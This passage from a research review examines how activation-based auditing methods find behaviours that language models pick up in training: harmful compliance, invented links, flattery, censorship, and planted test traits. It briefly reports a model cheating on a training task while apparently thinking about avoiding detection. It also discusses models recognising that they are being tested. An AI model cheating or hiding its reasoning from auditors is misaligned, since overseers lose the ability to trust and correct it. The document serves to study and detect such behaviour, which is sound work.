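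A developer could instead compare each checkpoint with the next. Suppose that ordinary training moves the activations by one unit in each of ten intervals, always in the same direction, and the behaviour adds one unit in total along another direction. Over the whole of training, the ratio of ordinary change to the behaviour is 10 to 1. If the behaviour arose within a single interval, the ratio in that interval is 1 to 1, and it should be much easier to see. If it grew evenly, the ratio is 10 to 1 in every interval and the auditor has gained nothing. (Real training won't be this regular.)

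The reference model can already show some of the behaviour. OLMo had a mild tendency to bring up submarines, and comparisons with a reference still revealed the much stronger fixation in the organisms. A checkpoint with a mild form of a behaviour might therefore be enough to reveal a large increase, but it wouldn't reveal a habit that had stayed the same since that checkpoint.

Earlier checkpoints might also help with oracles. The clean oracle in the follow-up came from the SFT checkpoint and could still read organisms that had gone through a full DPO stage after it. An oracle can therefore work across at least one stage of post-training in a small model. Fornasiere and colleagues leave open whether an oracle trained from an early checkpoint can reliably audit a much later one.

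## Behaviours that ordinary training produced

The most direct way to validate a model organism is to compare it with what it represents, a behaviour that a model acquired in ordinary training. Several studies have applied activation-based methods to such behaviours. The studies differ in how much the auditor knew beforehand and how well the researchers could confirm their findings.

### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

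*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared OLMo 2 7B checkpoints from before and after DPO. Both refused certain harmful requests, but the later checkpoint sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction about length or format (a "distractor"). On 120 such requests from real users, with 100 responses to each, a model retrained on the original preference data complied 7.63% of the time, while the pre-DPO (SFT) checkpoint almost never did. The 32B model complied 25% of the time.

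To trace the habit to its source, the researchers computed one vector for the change in behaviour and one for each preference pair. For a prompt p that gets response r₀ from the SFT checkpoint and r₁ from the DPO checkpoint, the change in behaviour is

v_behaviour = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

where ā is the average activation over the tokens of the response, here at layer 20. For a preference pair with prompt p_d, the vector is

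v_pair = ā(p_d, chosen) − ā(p_d, rejected)

These vectors compare the SFT checkpoint's activations on two different texts, so they can represent only behaviour that is already visible in the responses. The activation difference δ̄ in earlier sections instead compares two models on the same text.

Xiao and Aranguri averaged v_behaviour over 150 prompts that triggered the habit, then ranked all 378,341 pairs by cosine similarity to this average. Adding the average to the SFT checkpoint's activations raised compliance from 0% to 29% when a distractor was present and had little effect without one, so the vector seems specific to the habit. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

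Similarity alone doesn't show that these pairs caused the habit, so the researchers changed the data and repeated the DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Compliance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | – |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% | 13% |
| Remove the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by a language model that judged toxicity | 3.61% | 53% |
| Remove the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activations | 2.86% | 63% |
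| Swap chosen and rejected in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% | 35% |
| Swap them in the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activations | 1.66% | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from four suspect source models | 1.17% | 85% |

This is good causal evidence, which few studies of unplanted behaviour have. But some of the reductions are less specific than they look. Even swapping random pairs cut compliance by about a third. The four suspect models, which the researchers picked with a variant of the ranking, wrote 24% of all chosen responses, so the last row involves removing at least 24% of the data.

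It is also unclear how much the activations added. The toxicity judge, which read only the text, did better than the activation ranking when the researchers removed just 3,000 pairs (3.48% compliance, against 5.13%). Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, depending on the number removed, so gaps of less than a point may reflect chance differences between training runs. The activation ranking cost about $30, though, compared with $500 for the judge.

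To look for habits beyond the one they had already identified, the researchers took random user prompts and random preference pairs, computed the similarity between every prompt's vector and every pair's, and clustered the results. One cluster reflected increased use of bold text, which the DPO checkpoint produced about six times as often as the SFT checkpoint. Another reflected longer replies to greetings, and a third linked harmful requests to pairs that rewarded compliance.

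The paper credits this technique with revealing the distractor habit. The web version, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, is more cautious. The cluster mixed requests with and without distractors, and Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that clustering alone would find the habit again. A person still had to read the examples and notice what they had in common. At least for the 1B model, a developer would also have had a reason to look without any white-box method, because the model's published safety score fell during DPO.

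### Predicting what preference data will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict unplanted behaviours before the model had learned them. They used Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the matching SFT data and fitted a sparse autoencoder to its activations at layer 24. They then ran the autoencoder on the preference data and grouped features that tended to be active together.

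The prediction rests on a simple comparison. Suppose that for prompts about sensitive personal problems, features for web links are more active in the chosen response than in the rejected one by 0.30 on average, and that for all other prompts the gap is 0.05. The difference is

Δ = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25

which predicts that DPO will teach the model to add links when the subject is sensitive. (These figures are invented.) Subtracting the gap for other prompts removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer.

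Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and measured how much each group of features had changed in the model's own responses. Their predictions for response features that particular regions of the dataset rewarded explained 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt explained only 58%. They expected this drop because a group of prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

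The same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so a behaviour for which it has no features would be missing from both and wouldn't lower the R² of 0.9. The score therefore doesn't show that the method finds 90% of new behaviours. The prompts for the measurements also came from Dolci.

The specific behaviours that the researchers found and then confirmed in the trained model are more useful to an auditor. DPO made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, which standard safety benchmarks also showed. It also made them give more links to resources on sensitive topics, and nearly all of these links were invented. The model became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and more willing to write a peculiar genre of crude fan fiction that the data had rewarded.

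Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that general tests of sycophancy showed roughly no change after DPO, but that the model had begun to praise users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. An ordinary evaluation would probably have missed such a narrow trigger, but the researchers used the features to work out where to look.

Changing the training to prevent these behaviours worked less well. For the four behaviours that depended on the kind of prompt, the best intervention reduced each one on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. These weak results can't confirm the attribution the way Xiao and Aranguri's retraining did.

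Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in the same pipeline by altering 5% of the SFT and DPO data. One trait was a habit of mentioning goblins, which then appeared in about half of the model's responses. Several interventions reduced it substantially. The experiment used a direction computed from separate examples of each trait, so it tested whether researchers could suppress a behaviour they had already specified, though Goodfire presents it as validation that the pipeline can find and fix a known problem. A habit that appears in half of all responses is also a much easier target than flattery confined to odd physics questions.

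### Audits of released models

Most outside auditors have neither a company's training data nor its earlier checkpoints. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, needed neither because they compared a model with one from another developer. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of two models from one set of features. Their version reserves some features for each model so that shared features don't hide the differences.

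Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B revealed a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Another comparison revealed a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Researchers then steered the models with these features to confirm what the features did. Steering turned Qwen's censorship on and off and made Llama assert American superiority, but steering Llama in the opposite direction had no interpretable effect.

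Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but not how often the model behaves that way without steering. The comparison also can't detect habits the two models share, such as flattery, if both learned it from similar preference data. About 5% of the crosscoder's 131,072 features belonged to only one of the models, which leaves thousands of candidates to investigate. People are likely to follow up the ones they recognise, such as political censorship in Chinese models, which was already well known.

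Developers can check their findings against more evidence. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated why early checkpoints sometimes responded to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied natural language autoencoders to five such conversations. The output referred to the other language well before the model wrote in it, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native English speaker. In one conversation, the model still responded in Russian after the researchers replaced the word "vodka", which had looked like an obvious cause, with "champagne".

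This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Finding such data strongly supports the explanation, though retraining without that data would have been a more direct test. People had already noticed the language switching in the model's responses, so the autoencoder helped to explain a known behaviour.

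Findings about something that never appears in the output are harder to confirm. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the autoencoder's text indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. The cheating can be verified from the output, but the thought is only inferred from the activations. The autoencoders' text can also include false details, such as the name of a king who is never mentioned in the passage about a historical dynasty that the model was given. The researchers therefore trust recurring themes more than details.

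Researchers can test whether a representation affects behaviour even when they can't check the content of a thought. For its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic compared the model's internal representations at different points in training. It then inhibited representations of being tested and measured the effect on the model's behaviour in test scenarios. A change in behaviour is evidence that the representation matters, even if its label is slightly wrong.

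### Censorship as a natural testbed

The studies so far provide little evidence about whether model organisms rank methods correctly, because each develops or applies one main method. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, compared many methods, including some that had succeeded on planted secrets. They used two Qwen3 models that often refuse or give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly and so evidently learned the facts. They tested the methods on 90 questions generated by another language model and graded the answers against over 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model.

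Two methods that had helped uncover planted secrets didn't carry over to the censored models. In the first, auditors wrote the start of the user's next message and let the model finish it. This had often revealed planted secrets, but on the censored models it produced less honest text than simply asking. The second method used sparse autoencoders. On the censored models, most of their features only reflected the words in the text, and the researchers found no evidence that the autoencoders were effective.

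Linear probes, another white-box method, did better. These are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The researchers trained them on statements about unrelated subjects, and they could tell the censored models' false answers from true ones. In the smaller model, the probes did about as well as asking the model to judge its own answer, and in the larger one they did worse.

We would expect these failures if testing on planted secrets gives the wrong ranking of methods, but they could have other causes. The Taboo models hide a single word, while the Qwen models hold back many facts, and the models and autoencoders differ too. The censorship is natural in that no researcher planted it for a test, but Qwen's developers presumably trained it in on purpose, so it may resemble a planted behaviour more than an accidental habit does.

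Natural testbeds also depend on their builders' choices. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions for a censored model and kept those it answered least accurately. They preferred questions that the model sometimes lied about and sometimes answered truthfully over questions it always refused. They expect that abliteration, which removes the direction for refusal from the model's weights, would easily have been the best method on questions the model always refused. The best method for the same censored model could therefore depend on which questions the researchers kept.

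### Selection bias and missing denominators

These cases show that activations can help people find, explain or trace behaviours that nobody planted for a test, so methods that use activations can work without the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. The cases don't show how often these methods work, because the studies include only behaviours that somebody managed to find.

An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose that a model has 100 unplanted habits. A method has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. On average it finds

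20 × 0.90 + 80 × 0.05 = 18 + 4 = 22

so its true success rate is 22%. Now suppose that researchers turn those 22 habits into a benchmark and run the method again, with the same chances as before. It finds

(18 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.05) / 22 = 16.4 / 22 = 75%

of them. A benchmark of natural behaviours can therefore flatter a method more than a benchmark of planted ones, where researchers choose the behaviours before anyone looks for them.

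Testing a white-box method on behaviours that people noticed without it, such as the language switching in Claude, would avoid favouring that method. However, these behaviours would not include ones that are hard to see in a model's responses, where auditors most need white-box methods.

These cases also call for caution because the investigators had access to training data. Xiao and Aranguri analysed the preference data directly, as did Bhalla and colleagues, and Anthropic could search its own data. An auditor with only the finished model couldn't have repeated any of this work. The cases also don't settle the dispute about the methods that researchers usually test on organisms, such as the logit lens and activation oracles. Matching responses to preference pairs doesn't show that either method would have revealed the distractor habit from the average difference between two checkpoints.

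### Comparing a natural behaviour with a planted copy

A direct test would apply the same methods to a natural behaviour and to planted copies of it expressed at the same rate. OLMo 2 7B is a good candidate, because Xiao and Aranguri have already shown how to produce versions of the model with the distractor habit and with most of it removed. Researchers could build the following set.

| Model | How to make it | Distractor habit |
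|---|---|---|
| Natural | ordinary DPO on the original data | about 7.6% |
| Clean | DPO without the pairs that cause the habit | as low as possible |
| Integrated copy | DPO on the clean data plus new pairs that teach the habit | tuned to 7.6% |
| Post-hoc copies | the clean model, then brief TD, SDF or DPO on new data | tuned to 7.6% |
| Post-hoc copy from natural data | the clean model, then brief DPO on the pairs removed earlier | tuned to 7.6% |

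The last model would be especially informative because it learns the habit from pairs that nobody wrote to teach it, with those pairs concentrated at the end of training. If its habit were much easier to find than the natural model's, the concentration would be the likely cause. If the habit were easier to find only in the copies trained on new data, the cause would be the researchers' data. The integrated copy would test whether mixing such data into the DPO stage, as Szablewski and colleagues did, is close enough to natural acquisition.

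Models can reach the same average rate in different ways, so the copies should match the natural model on each prompt as closely as possible. They should also refuse the same requests when there is no distractor. Wang and colleagues compare an organism's capabilities and naturalness with those of the model it started from, but here the natural model would be a better baseline.

Each method's output, from every layer, would then go to investigators who don't know the habit. The models they audit should include the clean model, so that the researchers can count false alarms. Methods that need a reference model should use the SFT checkpoint in every audit. Using the clean model instead would favour the post-hoc copies, because they differ from it only by their brief extra training.

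One habit could show whether planted copies are easier to find, but comparing the ranking of methods would take several. If the copies carried no information about which of two methods does better on natural behaviours, the two orders would still agree on all of five habits with probability

(1/2)⁵ = 0.03

so five is about the minimum, even if every result is clear-cut. Other candidates include the invented links, the flattery about physics, and a weakness in OLMo 3 that Xiao and Aranguri found with their clustering technique. In that case, DPO raised harmful responses to certain role-play prompts from 39% to 70%.

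At least some of the behaviours should be ones that people found without using activations. OLMo 2's habit of making up cutoff dates would qualify, and researchers with the SFT data from before and after the team filtered it could train the model with and without the habit.
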